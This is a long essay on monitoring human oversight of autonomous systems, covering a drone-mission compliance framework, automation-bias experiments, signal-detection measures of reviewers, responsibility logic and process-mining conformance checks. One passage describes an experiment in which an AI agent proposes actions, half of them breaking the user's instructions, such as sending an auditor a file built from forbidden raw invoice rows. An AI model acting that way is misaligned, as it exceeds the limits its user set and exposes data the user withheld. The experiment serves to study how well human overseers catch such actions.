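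Verdiesen defends the sample size by arguing that a small group of specialists can provide rich information on a narrow subject. That is a reasonable defence of using the study to collect opinions, but it doesn't help to show that the discussion caused the swap. Verdiesen also asked four other experts to review the results. Two replied, and both said they could use the results in their work, but their replies don't test the causal claim.

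The discussion showed more about how difficult it is to set requirements. Military participants thought the 99% figure made the system more reliable, but a computer vision expert thought 99% was too uncertain. A group without that expert might have accepted the figure as a safeguard.

Participants also chose relevant values from a list that Verdiesen had prepared, including safety, accountability, predictability and five others. When asked what was missing, they named distinction, necessity and precaution, among others. Distinction, which means telling combatants from civilians, is a basic principle of the law of war, so its absence shows that a prepared list can omit important values.

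Verdiesen did not turn the chosen values into norms for the Petri net. The deliberation concerned an armed drone, but the simulation used an unarmed one, partly because some of the researchers were uncomfortable working on an autonomous weapon. The dissertation therefore has an example of choosing values and an example of checking norms, but no case in which the norms being checked come from the chosen values.

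### What the model has shown so far

The model, which Verdiesen and colleagues call a toy example, shows that people can set norms for one kind of mission before take-off and check them after landing without access to the drone's software. But the three route norms are unusually easy to check because each concerns positions on a map. Verdiesen and colleagues leave privacy near a village, which is harder to define, for future work.

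The model omits some steps of real mission planning and may not apply to other kinds of autonomous system. Nobody can see a violation or intervene during the flight. The simulation was not a field trial, so it doesn't show how many violations evaluators would miss, how long the checks would take or whether crews would fill in the debrief report honestly.

The dissertation proposes two ways to evaluate the simulation but reports no results from either. In the first, software would calculate every state the net can reach, which could reveal, for example, whether a mission can get stuck or whether any sequence of steps leads to a flight without approval. In the second, experts on military drones would judge whether the net matches real procedures, preferably with an independent researcher in charge. Verdiesen says there was not enough time to validate the simulation or the wider framework.

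Experts could notice that a net misrepresents how crews work even if it has no dead ends, but they could also overlook a dead end that checking the net would reveal. Showing that the monitoring works in practice would take more than both methods together. It would require trials with known violations, so that researchers could count how many the evaluators detect.

No published work from 2025 or 2026 appears to have run such a trial. Several recent proposals are related but do not test this framework. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) separates the task that people carry out with an AI system from a surrounding layer of human oversight, which includes monitoring and intervention. *Ensuring the exercise of human agency in AI-based military systems* (2025) argues for building human agency into every stage of a system's life, from before development to review after use.

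In *A Human-Centric Framework*, Deveraux (2026) proposes measures for the US military that would give a monitor more human conduct to check. Deveraux recommends certifying the people who plan for or use autonomous weapons, and giving them a checklist of restrictions to consider for each mission. After an accident, the military would formally investigate and add the lessons to a database, much as it already does for aviation safety.

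The closest thing to a test is *Ethical Oversight Under Fire* (Schipper, 2025), a master's thesis about lethal autonomous weapons in the Royal Netherlands Army. Schipper uses three policy documents and eleven interviews with military stakeholders to compare the Comprehensive Human Oversight Framework and the Glass Box with army practice. Schipper finds the framework useful for locating gaps in oversight but less useful for deciding how to close them.

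Schipper also finds that the Glass Box helps turn abstract norms into behaviour that people can audit, but that it has limited value for norms such as distinction and proportionality. Proportionality forbids attacks that would cause civilian harm excessive compared with the military advantage, so checking it requires judging what an attacker could expect at the time. A record of positions can show whether a surveillance drone crossed a restricted zone, but not whether an attack was proportionate. Schipper concludes that overseeing lethal weapons requires opening the black box, continuous testing and stronger institutions.

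## Whether the human operator is a monitored subject

Verdiesen and colleagues count the operator among the things a monitor should check. Their reasons can be put together as an argument:

1. What the system does depends on what the operator does.
2. Some of the system's norms tell the operator to do something, or not to.
3. A monitor can observe whether the operator follows them.
4. Therefore, a check that leaves out the operator cannot show that the system adheres to its norms.

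The drone flight fits the claim about dependence, since the crew checks the weather, plans the route and launches. But the flight also depends on whoever drew the map and built the aircraft, and nobody proposes to monitor them on every mission, so dependence is not sufficient to make someone a monitored subject. It is not necessary either, because an operator who skips the approval commits a violation even if the officer would have granted it and the flight would have been identical.

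The argument depends mainly on the claim that norms apply to the operator. If operators must not launch without approval, a monitor with no information about approvals can't establish that they obeyed. Rewording the norm as "no mission flies without an approval on file" changes little, because an officer still has to file the approval. The claim fails for some systems. If every norm concerned the aircraft's position, an accurate position log would be enough to check compliance.

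Observability is the weakest premise, because a launch and a signature leave records but an officer's thinking before signing does not. The conclusion holds without this premise, though. If nobody can tell whether the officer considered the mission, no check can show adherence, whether or not it includes the officer. Observability instead supports the further claim that monitoring the operator would help.

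Regimentation is an exception to the conclusion. If a lock requires an approval code, engineers can test the lock instead of watching operators. But they would still not know whether the officer read the plan before issuing the code, or gave the crew a week's worth of codes in advance.

### Three roles for one operator

In the drone framework, an operator can be a norm addressee, who must follow the rules for planning and approval. The operator can also be an observer, because Verdiesen and colleagues allow operators to do some checks by hand. Operators can also use the resulting report, responding to its findings and applying them to the next mission.

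A person who holds all three roles has a conflict of interest. Suppose an operator skips the weather check and a strong wind pushes the drone into a restricted zone. After landing, the same operator compares the flight path with the zone, writes the debrief report and decides what the crew should do differently. The operator could leave out the violation, or report the wind and omit the skipped check. Even if the report is honest, the operator could decide that no change is necessary.

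An honest operator can also give a false report. An operator who planned the route with an outdated map may use the same map to evaluate it, and so report that the drone stayed out of the zone when it did not. A second person with a current map would catch the error.

The role of observer is the easiest to give to someone else. Another crew can evaluate the flight, and software can compare positions with boundaries. The operator should still use the report, because the person who flew the mission can learn from it and may know why something went wrong. A small unit without a spare crew could have an outsider repeat a random sample of the evaluations.

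### Adherence in form and in substance

Many operators also have to check a machine's output, which makes them monitors of the machine as well as monitored subjects. Their norm is usually some version of "review this before you approve it". Operators adhere to it in form when they produce the required record, such as a signature, and in substance when they do the review that the record is supposed to certify.

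Edit records alone often can't show whether a person reviewed a machine's output. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* measured how much physicians changed visit notes drafted by an AI system. Physicians left 143 of the 960 notes with editing data (14.9%) unchanged. They might have read these notes and found nothing to correct, or they might not have read them. The average share of words changed ranged from 1.9% for one physician to 69.3% for another, and it's hard to tell which of them reviewed more carefully.

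A record full of activity can also be misleading. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people oversaw AI agents that were producing code. They tested the code and looked at its results, but they did not make the one check that could have revealed a hidden fault. Their confidence was about the same on every task, although their success at finding defects varied substantially.

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green surveyed 41 such policies and argued that people are unable to perform the oversight they require, so the policies make faulty algorithms look legitimate without fixing them. Green wanted agencies to show that oversight works before relying on it. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS, 2025) similarly warns that just including a human is unlikely to prevent wrongful or harmful outcomes.

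Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, describe two ways to check whether human oversight meets regulatory requirements. An auditor can use a checklist, with items such as whether the overseer has had training and whether there is a stop button. Or researchers can watch overseers at work and measure whether they detect bad outputs and override them. Checklists take little effort but mostly show whether oversight is formally in place. Testing overseers shows how well they perform, but it requires expertise, and the results may not carry over to another job or even to the next version of the system.

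### Whether reviewers catch the errors

Several recent experiments bear on Green's claim that people cannot do the checking. The results depend heavily on the kind of error.

Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, asked 2,784 people to check greenhouse gas figures taken from tables in company reports. Each figure was labelled "according to the AI", although the researchers had written the suggestions. Participants caught 82% of spelling errors, such as confused digits, and about 77% of figures from the wrong year or category. They caught only 31% of errors that broke the definitions for the task, even though the definitions were at the bottom of every screen.

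Half the participants had to supply the right figure whenever they rejected a suggestion. This group rejected fewer suggestions, so they missed more real errors but raised fewer false alarms, and their overall accuracy barely differed from the others' (68% against 66%). Requiring reviewers to justify every refusal can therefore push them towards approval, even if the rule is intended as a safeguard. A bonus for the most accurate tenth of participants had no meaningful effect, though it was only 75 pence.

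Professional knowledge helps less than one might hope. In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues, 2026), 48 participants classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal with help from an AI system. The researchers told them the system had been 96% accurate in validation, but lowered its accuracy over four blocks of ten recordings, from 90% to 60%, 50% and finally 0%.

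In the last block every recommendation was wrong. Each question had only two possible answers, so the participants' 58% accuracy in that block was also the share of wrong recommendations they rejected. Random guessing would have given 50%. Afterwards only six of the 48 participants reported without prompting that the system had become less reliable, and 18 did when asked directly about changes.

Half the participants had to record their own answer before seeing the recommendation. This did not help. In the last block, they rejected 52% of the wrong recommendations, against 65% in the other group. Their first answers did not become less accurate as the system failed, so they must sometimes have given up a right answer for a wrong one. The study is a limited guide to hospitals because 18 of the 48 "physicians" were final-year medical students and nobody could examine a patient. But experience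 made no difference to the results.

Experience did make a difference in an older study by Dratsch and colleagues, which *Augmentation or erosion?* describes. Twenty-seven radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI product. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the share fell from 82.3% to 45.5%.

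General training in AI use did not prevent automation bias in a 2025 trial, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. All 44 physicians had completed a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. Those who received advice with deliberate errors in three of six cases scored 14 percentage points lower on diagnostic reasoning, after adjustment, than those who received error-free advice.

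Warnings about specific cases look more promising. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 physicians with AI training also faced errors in three of six cases. Some saw the AI system's general accuracy on benchmarks and, for each case, a traffic-light signal based on ratings from three other AI models. They scored 7.6 points higher than those who saw neither cue.

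Reviewers may also treat the same mistake differently depending on who they think made it. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, gave 1,339 Greek teachers a piece of student work with a grade of 5 out of 10. Each answer was already marked correct or incorrect, so teachers could work out the fair grade. When the fair grade was 8, the teachers' own grades were an average of 1.39 points away from it if they thought a colleague had given the 5, and 1.59 points away if they thought an AI system had. A regression estimated the effect of the AI label at 0.30 points. When the fair grade was 2, the label made no significant difference.

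Two studies of pathologists seem more reassuring, but their percentages count every assessment, including those in which the AI system was right. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), experts gave up a correct judgement for wrong AI advice in 38 of 560 assessments, or about 7%. In *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), adopting a wrong AI answer caused harm in 12 of 5,264 observations, or 0.2%. The lung system was wrong 120 times, so harm occurred in 10% of the cases where it could have. The 0.2% figure is therefore low more because the system was accurate than because reviewers rejected its errors. The 10% rate is still much better than the radiologists', and it suggests that reviewers can do well with an accurate system and a task they know.

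### Counting false alarms as well as hits

A reviewer who rejects everything catches every error and is useless. *Keeping an Eye on AI* therefore treats the monitoring of AI systems as signal detection, the task of telling a signal from noise. Two numbers describe how someone performs. The hit rate $H$ is the share of bad items the reviewer rejects, and the false-alarm rate $F$ is the share of good items the reviewer rejects. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) gives the standard formulas for combining them:

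$$d' = \Phi^{-1}(H) - \Phi^{-1}(F), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\left[\Phi^{-1}(H) + \Phi^{-1}(F)\right]$$

The function $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. Sensitivity, $d'$, measures how well the reviewer tells bad items from good ones, and is zero for someone who rejects both equally often. The criterion, $c$, measures whether the reviewer leans towards approval or rejection, and here a positive value means approval.

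*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) reports a study in which 80 volunteers made 960 decisions about actions proposed by an AI agent. Half the actions broke the user's instructions. In one scenario, the user allows the agent to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent asks to send the auditor a file that looks harmless, but it built the file from raw invoice rows several steps earlier.

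With a plain prompt that described only the next action, participants refused 54 of 120 unsafe actions and 10 of 120 legitimate ones. So $H = 0.45$ and $F = 0.083$, which gives

$$d' = -0.126 - (-1.383) \approx 1.26, \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}(-0.126 - 1.383) \approx 0.75$$

The same calculation for the other three interfaces, using the pooled counts for each, gives:

| What reviewers saw | Unsafe actions refused | Legitimate actions refused | $d'$ | $c$ |
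|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 45.0% | 8.3% | 1.26 | 0.75 |
| Exact details of the action | 56.7% | 10.0% | 1.45 | 0.56 |
| Details, user's instructions and a log of earlier events | 67.5% | 12.5% | 1.60 | 0.35 |
| The same facts, with the relevant events linked and their combined effect stated | 75.8% | 14.2% | 1.77 | 0.19 |

With each row of the table, reviewers are better at telling unsafe actions from legitimate ones and also more willing to refuse. The hit rate alone can't separate these two changes. The difference between the last two rows is uncertain, with an adjusted estimate of 7.9 percentage points fewer unsafe approvals and a 95% interval from 19.7 fewer to 3.8 more. The gap between the first and last rows is much larger, and it came from what the reviewers could see. A monitor that blamed the first group for approving 55% of the unsafe actions would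 be blaming them for not noticing facts that the prompt didn't show.

Half of the actions in this experiment were unsafe, a much higher proportion than would be expected in ordinary work. This matters because people adjust to the proportion they see. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) varied how often the target appeared among cases with known answers. When the share rose from 20% to 50%, labellers missed fewer targets and raised more false alarms. Hit rates from a test with many errors may therefore overestimate how well people detect errors in a job where they are rare.

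### Approving a target in twenty seconds

In accounts published by *+972 Magazine* and *Local Call* in April 2024, six Israeli intelligence officers said that a system called Lavender marked people in Gaza as suspected militants and that the army used its output to choose bombing targets. One officer reported spending about 20 seconds on each target before authorising an attack, mainly to confirm that the person was male, and described the human role as a "rubber stamp". The Israeli army denied using an AI system to identify militants. It described the software as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said its directives require analysts to examine each target independently.

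Anonymous testimony and an official denial are not enough to establish what happened. But the directive, as the army describes it, is the kind of norm this section covers, and it raises the question of what an outside monitor would have to observe to distinguish an independent examination from approval without scrutiny.

A minimum time is poor evidence that a person has reviewed something properly. In the experiment by Beck and colleagues, people spent an average of 55 seconds on a figure whether they judged it correctly or not. Those who spent longer on the whole task were somewhat more accurate, but they also rejected more correct figures. In the study by Hossain and colleagues, participants took a median of 33 seconds with the linked display and 39 with the log, and did at least as well with the display. A person can also meet a minimum time by opening a file and waiting. Time is more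 useful for showing that a review was inadequate. If the directive requires an analyst to read material that takes ten minutes, an approval after 20 seconds is a violation.

A better norm would specify what the analyst has to verify. Confirming that a target is male is a check, but it provides very little evidence that he is a combatant. The norm could require the analyst to open the intelligence behind the identification and write a reason for accepting the identification that doesn't rely on the system's rating. The access log and the written reason would be observable, and a second analyst could compare the reason with the intelligence. Under pressure, though, analysts might paste in the same sentence every time.

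The most direct way to test whether analysts' review is substantive is to give them cases with known errors and count their hits and false alarms. In targeting, this would have to happen in a simulation, because a planted error that slipped through could kill someone. The test would show how well analysts detect errors under the tested conditions, including a 20-second limit if they work under one, but not whether any particular approval followed a proper review.

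Such a test also needs cases with an undisputed right answer. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) discusses the difficulty of finding them in hiring, where EU discrimination law relies more on context and judicial intuition than on statistics. If lawyers disagree about whether a decision was fair, it is hard to show that the overseer deferred too much to the machine. People can disagree just as much about whether someone was a lawful target.

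No single observable norm separates a real review from a rubber stamp. A monitor could sometimes prove that an approval was a rubber stamp by checking how long it took or whether anyone opened the files. To conclude that the review was real, it would need the analyst's reasons, someone else's check of those reasons, and evidence that analysts who work this way catch errors.

### The objection from workplace surveillance

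Every extra record of what an operator does is also surveillance of an employee. *A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Electronic Performance Monitoring on Work Outcomes* (Ravid et al., 2023) combined 94 samples with more than 23,000 people and found no evidence that monitoring improves performance. It also found that monitoring increases stress whatever form it takes, and that workers had better attitudes when the monitoring was more transparent and less invasive.

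Siegel, König and Lazar (2022) found similar results in an earlier meta-analysis of 70 samples. The correlation between monitoring and performance was close to zero (−0.01). Monitoring was associated with slightly more stress (0.11), slightly lower job satisfaction (−0.10) and slightly more counterproductive behaviour (0.09), such as breaking workplace rules.

The law also limits how employers may monitor employees. In *Bărbulescu v. Romania* (2017), a company had read an employee's messages on a work account and dismissed the employee for using the account for personal messages. The European Court of Human Rights held that the national courts had failed to protect the employee's private life. Those courts should have asked, among other things, whether the employee had advance notice of the monitoring, how far it went and whether less intrusive measures would have been enough.

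The EU's AI Act bans AI systems that infer workers' emotions, except for medical or safety reasons. The ban could affect anyone who wants to use software to detect whether an overseer is still paying attention. Langer and colleagues point out that the rules treat fatigue as a physical state, which a system may infer, but that fatigue can also be a symptom of depression.

The objection only partly applies, because these meta-analyses measure whether monitoring improves people's work, while normative monitoring is meant to establish whether they followed a norm. A record of approvals can be good evidence even if it improves nobody's performance. But this research gives little support to the claim that monitoring operators will make them more careful.

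Being monitored is still stressful and intrusive, which is a reason to monitor duties and decisions instead of persons. For the drone mission, a monitor needs to record whether the approving officer opened the plan, what the officer decided, when and why. It doesn't need keystrokes, eye movements, private messages or a score for the officer's mood. It also doesn't have to examine every mission closely, since Verdiesen and colleagues accept checks at random intervals for less crucial requirements. Staff should know in advance what the unit records, and investigators should look up a name only when someone must answer for a violation.

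This narrower option does not fully remove the problem, because a decision record still concerns an identifiable person. Ravid and colleagues' finding on stress also gives no reason to think narrow monitoring is stress-free. Tests with planted errors are harder to defend as impersonal, because a hit rate measures how well someone does their job.

Small tests are a poor basis for judging individuals. A reviewer who catches 75% of errors in the long run will catch five or fewer out of ten about 8% of the time by chance. In a group of forty equally good reviewers, about three would appear to miss at least half the errors. Pooling all the reviewers' results would give a much steadier estimate of how well the review works, and the unit could publish that figure without naming anyone.

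## Whether a procedure is a monitored subject

A drone unit might write its mission procedure as seven steps: check the map, check the weather, check the flight limits, approve, fly, review the route and write the debrief. This is a straight-line version of the Petri net described earlier. An inspector who "monitors the procedure" could be doing any of three things.

The inspector could accept the procedure as the norm and check the crew against it. The crew is then the monitored subject, and the inspector only has to know which version of the procedure was in force. *Governing Governance* gives a formal account of when a change to the rules is valid. If a squadron leader with no authority over the procedure emails everyone to drop the weather check, a crew that drops it has still departed from the valid version.

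The inspector could instead check whether a mission went through the procedure. The inspector would then be checking the execution, which is the events of one mission, whoever performed them. This can reveal faults that a check of results would miss. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontic Logic* distinguishes goal norms, which judge an action by the state it ends in, from process norms, which also cover the states along the way. An unapproved flight that brings back good pictures may satisfy every goal norm and still break a process norm.

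Or the inspector could ask whether the procedure is good enough, which requires a higher norm. *Governing Governance* applies this idea to SHINE, a Delft project for pooling sensors such as phones and weather radars. The owners of each group of sensors would write their own rules, but a higher set of rules would require them to punish anyone who contributes erroneous data. Software can compare the two sets before any sensor collects data. An air force could similarly require someone outside the crew to approve every flight. A unit whose procedure let operators approve their own missions would violate that requirement, even if its crews followed the procedure exactly.

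Whoever wrote or adopted a bad procedure can be held responsible for it. It is less obvious who is at fault when a good procedure is in force but a step is skipped during a mission.

### Whether a procedure can violate a norm

A procedure isn't an agent, even though people say that "the procedure failed". *Ought, Agents, and Actions* (Schroeder, 2010) distinguishes two uses of "ought". "The meeting ought to start at noon" evaluates a state of affairs, and nobody would hold the meeting accountable for starting late. "You ought to see a doctor" prescribes an action for a particular agent.

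Schroeder's example is Luckless Larry, who has lost his family, his job and his health. If there is any justice, he ought to win the lottery. But telling him to win would be useless advice, because winning isn't in his power, and he is not accountable if he loses. The "ought" of advice applies only to what an agent is able to do, and an agent who ignores it is open to criticism.

Like the sentence about the meeting, "The weather ought to be checked before the flight" describes how a mission should go without naming anyone. So an execution can fail to be as it ought to be, but only a person or organisation can fail to do what they ought to do.

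Deontic logic, the logic of obligation, marks the difference with an operator for agency. Let $p$ mean that someone checks the weather before the flight, $O$ that something is obligatory, and $B_a$ that agent $a$ brings it about. Then

$$O\,p \qquad \text{and} \qquad O\,B_a\,p$$

are different claims. According to a view called the Meinong-Chisholm reduction, what Jane ought to do is simply what it ought to be that Jane does. The philosopher John Horty objects with a case in which someone can keep $5 or gamble it for a chance to win another $5. The best outcome is the one in which the person gambles and wins, so on the standard semantics it ought to be that the person gambles. Yet it doesn't seem true that the person ought to gamble. Critics reply that the standard semantics may be at fault and not the reduction.

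Monitoring doesn't require settling this dispute. Even if the reduction is right, the agent has to appear in the formula, and $O\,p$ doesn't determine which agent that is.

The fact that a procedure cannot violate a norm is also no reason to leave its execution unmonitored. A drone is a monitored subject, even though it can't be held responsible for anything either. A better objection is that monitoring the execution is redundant. If every step belongs to a person or machine, checking the execution seems to be just another way of checking those people and machines. This is right for most missions, but it depends on every step having an owner.

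### From a missing step to an addressee

Royakkers, Grossi and Dignum (2006), in *Organizational Structure and Responsibility*, start from a plan that allocates each task to a role. A person is "task-based responsible" for a task if they hold the role that the plan gives it to:

$$R^{tb}_i(\tau_j) := rea(i, r_j) \wedge \langle r_j : \tau_j \rangle \in Plan$$

Here $rea(i, r_j)$ means that person $i$ holds role $r_j$, and $\tau_j$ is the task. Causal responsibility is separate and falls on whoever made the goal unachievable, by acting or by failing to act.

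Suppose the record of a mission contains no approval. The plan assigns the approval task to the approving officer, and the roster lists who held that role on the day. The officer had delegated the task to a deputy, who forgot. The deputy caused the omission, but the officer still has task-based responsibility, because in this model delegating a task does not remove responsibility for it.

To blame a person, Royakkers and colleagues require that the person knew, or could have known, about the task and was able to do it. In their example, the chairman of an editorial board forgets to tell a member to review some papers within a week. The member causes the delay but isn't to blame for it. Likewise, an officer who never received the mission plan could not have approved it, and the monitor should look at whoever was supposed to send it.

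Shi (2023), in *Responsibility in Extensive Form Games*, reaches a similar result for executive clemency in Montana, where a board had to recommend clemency before the governor could grant it. If the board refuses, the governor never has a choice to make, so Shi does not hold the governor responsible for seeing to it that the prisoner stays in prison.

One missing event can also involve two violations. If the plan did reach the officer, the officer failed to decide on it, and the operator broke a separate rule by launching anyway.

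### When nobody was assigned the step

If the procedure requires a weather check without naming who does it, and no plan or roster assigns the job, the method above returns no name.

One alternative is to ask who could have prevented the omission. Shi calls a person counterfactually responsible for an outcome if they had a strategy that would have prevented it. By this definition, everyone on the crew is counterfactually responsible for the missed weather check, since any of them could have looked at the forecast.

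For other steps, nobody is responsible under the same test. *Higher-Order Responsibility* (2025) describes two factories that each hold 20 kilograms of a pollutant, under a rule that neither may dump it. Neither factory can guarantee by itself that the rule is met, because the other might dump. So even if only one dumps, neither is counterfactually responsible, and there is a "responsibility gap". An approval that needs two signatures has the same structure. If two officers decide at the same time and one refuses to sign, even the one who refused is not responsible under the test. Knowing who could have prevented an omission therefore seems to be a poor substitute for knowing who was assigned the step.

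Higher-order responsibility means being responsible for the fact that nobody is responsible. Shi proves that, when people act in turn, someone is always responsible at a high enough order. The proof concerns who could have prevented the gap in responsibility, not who had a duty to prevent it.

The natural candidate to be responsible for the weather check is whoever allocates the steps, such as the squadron commander. The commander could be obliged to ensure that the check happens without having to do it, since one person can have an obligation that another may fulfil. If a norm requires the commander to assign every step, leaving one out violates that norm, and a monitor can find the omission in the roster before anyone flies.

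If no norm gives anyone that duty, no one has violated a norm, and blaming the nearest crew member would mean inventing one after the event. The monitor should record that the mission departed from the procedure and report the gap in the norms to the people who write them.

Checking each person against their duties would reveal nothing wrong, but checking the execution of the procedure would reveal that nobody looked at the weather. The redundancy objection therefore fails, and the execution should count as a monitored subject, although the procedure as a document should not.

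### Replaying a log against the procedure

Conformance checking compares a log of what was done with a model of the prescribed procedure. Bakhtiari (2025) explains in *Utilizing process mining in quality management* that a log needs at least three columns: the case, the activity and the time. A column for who did the work is optional. Even with that column, a step that nobody did has no row, so the name of the person who should have done it has to come from a plan or roster.

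Token replay runs the log through a Petri net of the procedure. Berti and van der Aalst (2020), in *A Novel Token-Based Replay Technique to Speed Up Conformance Checking*, set out the rules:

1. Put a token at the start of the net and count it as produced.
2. For each event in the log, consume the token in front of that step and produce one after it.
3. If there is no token in front of the step, insert one and count it as missing.
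4. At the end, consume the token in the final place, inserting a missing one if necessary. Count any others as remaining.

With $p$ tokens produced, $c$ consumed, $m$ missing and $r$ remaining, the fitness of the trace is

$$f = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(1 - \frac{m}{c}\right) + \tfrac{1}{2}\left(1 - \frac{r}{p}\right)$$

Suppose a crew skips approval. The token that the flight-limits check produced stays where it is, because only approval would consume it. There is no token in front of "fly", so the replay inserts one. The six steps in the log produce six tokens, and the starting token makes seven. They also consume six, and the final token makes seven. One token is missing and one remains, so

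$$f = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(1 - \tfrac{1}{7}\right) + \tfrac{1}{2}\left(1 - \tfrac{1}{7}\right) = \tfrac{6}{7} \approx 0.86$$

A crew that gets approval but skips the weather check has the same score. Fitness measures how far the log departs from the model, but not how serious the departure is.

The score can also be a poor guide to how many things went wrong. The table applies the formula to several versions of the mission. The last column gives the fewest insertions and deletions that would reconcile the log with the procedure.

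| What the log contains | $p$ | $c$ | $m$ | $r$ | $f$ | Fewest changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All seven steps in order | 8 | 8 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 0 |
| No approval | 7 | 7 | 1 | 1 | 0.86 | 1 |
| No weather check | 7 | 7 | 1 | 1 | 0.86 | 1 |
| No flight-limits check and no approval | 6 | 6 | 1 | 1 | 0.83 | 2 |
| No weather check and no approval | 6 | 6 | 2 | 2 | 0.67 | 2 |
| Approval only after the flight | 8 | 8 | 1 | 1 | 0.88 | 2 |

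Two skipped steps cost much less if they are next to each other, because a single inserted token gets the replay past both.

The replay also accepts a late approval as if it were in order, because the token left in front of "approve" is still there. In a log with many departures, spare tokens can build up and lead the replay to accept more wrong events. Berti and van der Aalst call this "token flooding" and warn that it can make the fitness of very irregular cases too high. Their method tries to identify and remove the spare tokens.

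### Alignments

The last column of the table comes from alignments, which *Computational Complexity of Alignments* (2026) calls the state-of-the-art technique. An alignment matches events in the log with steps in a permitted run of the model. An unmatched step in the model is called a model move, or insertion, and an unmatched event in the log is called a log move, or deletion. Software searches for the alignment with the lowest total penalty.

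For the unapproved flight, that is one insertion. A common way to turn the cost into a score is to divide it by the worst case, in which nothing matches, and subtract the result from one. The log has six events and the model seven, so the worst case is 13 and the score is $1 - 1/13 \approx 0.92$. Token replay gave the same flight 0.86, so scores are comparable only if they come from the same method.

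The two methods even rank late approval and no approval in opposite orders. Token replay scores late approval slightly higher, but an alignment needs two changes for late approval and only one for no approval.

Alignments can reflect how serious each deviation is if someone specifies it. *Federated Conformance Checking* (2025) defines alignments so that each kind of move can have its own weight. A unit could assign a weight of ten to a missing approval and one to a missing map check. Those weights are judgements about which steps matter, so the people who set the norms should choose them, not whoever installs the software.

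Knowing where a trace departs from the model is usually more useful than knowing the score. *A Task Taxonomy for Conformance Checking* (2025) explains that analysts read missing and remaining tokens as "local violations", which show where a trace went wrong. But a departure from the model is a violation only if the model contains a norm that applied. *Computational Complexity of Alignments* notes that departures can also reveal good practices that nobody thought of when designing the process.

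### Two studies of clinical guidelines

In *Process Mining and Conformance Checking of Long Running Processes*, Rinner, Helm and colleagues (2018) used alignments to check the follow-up care of 1,023 melanoma patients in Vienna against a guideline that prescribes ten years of visits, at intervals that depend on the stage of the cancer. Average fitness was a near-perfect 98.4%, even though 665 patients (65%) were "lost to follow-up", meaning that their surveillance at the clinic ended early.

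The most common trace, shared by 148 patients who came to one follow-up visit and never returned, scored 98.8%. The trace of another patient, who stayed for four years, skipped several visits and then left, scored 89.6%.

The penalties explain this odd ranking. Rinner and colleagues set a penalty of 1 for each missing event and 20 for each wrong one. They chose these values because the software's defaults made it treat a visit after a long absence as a mistake. They set the penalty for the "lost to follow-up" event to zero. A patient who left was therefore penalized for one missing event, the marker of still being in follow-up, but not for the years of visits that should have come next.

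They also compared fitness with survival. Among 246 patients who stayed in follow-up for more than two years, five-year survival was about 5% higher in the third with the highest fitness than in the third with the lowest. When they added patients with shorter follow-up, the effect reversed, because high fitness is easier to achieve over a short follow-up and many of those patients died early.

Savino, Chiloiro and colleagues (2023), in *A process mining approach for clinical guidelines compliance*, found very different results among 453 rectal cancer patients in Rome. They wrote the European Society for Medical Oncology's guideline as a set of rules and counted a patient as compliant only if their treatment satisfied every rule on its path. By that standard, 413 patients (91%) were non-compliant, including 230 of the 234 in the most advanced group.

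The hospital departed from the guideline mainly by giving radiotherapy doses slightly above the recommended range and by adding a drug, oxaliplatin, to chemotherapy. This doesn't mean that it was careless. The guideline allows 45 to 54 gray for a long course of radiotherapy, while the hospital's own protocols allowed up to 55, so a doctor who gave 55 gray could be following the hospital's procedure and departing from the European one. Deciding which procedure should be the norm takes a judgement about the procedures themselves, which checking the log cannot provide. Savino and colleagues say that later publications reported on some of the protocols that deviate from the guideline.

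The yes-or-no verdict is also the same for one extra gray of radiation as for a missing operation. Savino and colleagues suggest separating hard from soft constraints in future so that the software can report degrees of deviation.

### When the log is wrong

Both studies depended on data that people had entered. Staff in Vienna kept the melanoma registry by hand, and the researchers used the hospital's information system to find visits missing from the registry. A patient who moved to another clinic might have attended every visit there and still appear as lost. In Rome, 18 values for doses, drugs and surgery were missing. A rule about dose cannot confirm a treatment with no recorded dose, so some of the 413 deviations may be gaps in the data, although 18 missing values could account for only a few.

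*A novel trace-based sampling method for conformance checking* (2024) lists wrongly recorded activities, corrupted data and technical problems among the causes of apparent deviations. These can produce false alarms, as when an officer approves a mission by phone and nobody logs it. A missed deviation is worse for a monitor. If an operator ticks "weather checked" without looking at the forecast, the log fits the procedure perfectly and $f = 1$. Workplace checklists have the same problem.

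Recorded times can also be misleading. Bakhtiari found no measurable delay between consecutive tasks in a radiation oncology department's records, and suggests that the record system may open each task as soon as staff complete the previous one. Such a timestamp shows when the software changed a task's status, which may not be when anyone began work.

Recent advances help less with false log entries than with other problems. *Secure Conformance Checking using Token-based Replay and Homomorphic Encryption* (2026) runs token replay on encrypted data. That could let an outside body check a sensitive log without reading it, but encryption does not correct false entries.

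*Impact of Threshold Setting for Event Log Repair on Conformance Checking* (2025) studies how repairing faulty logs affects the check. Repair is risky when the purpose is to find violations. If software fills in a missing approval because most missions have one, it erases the omission that the monitor should detect. A monitor should keep the original log and mark every event the software adds.

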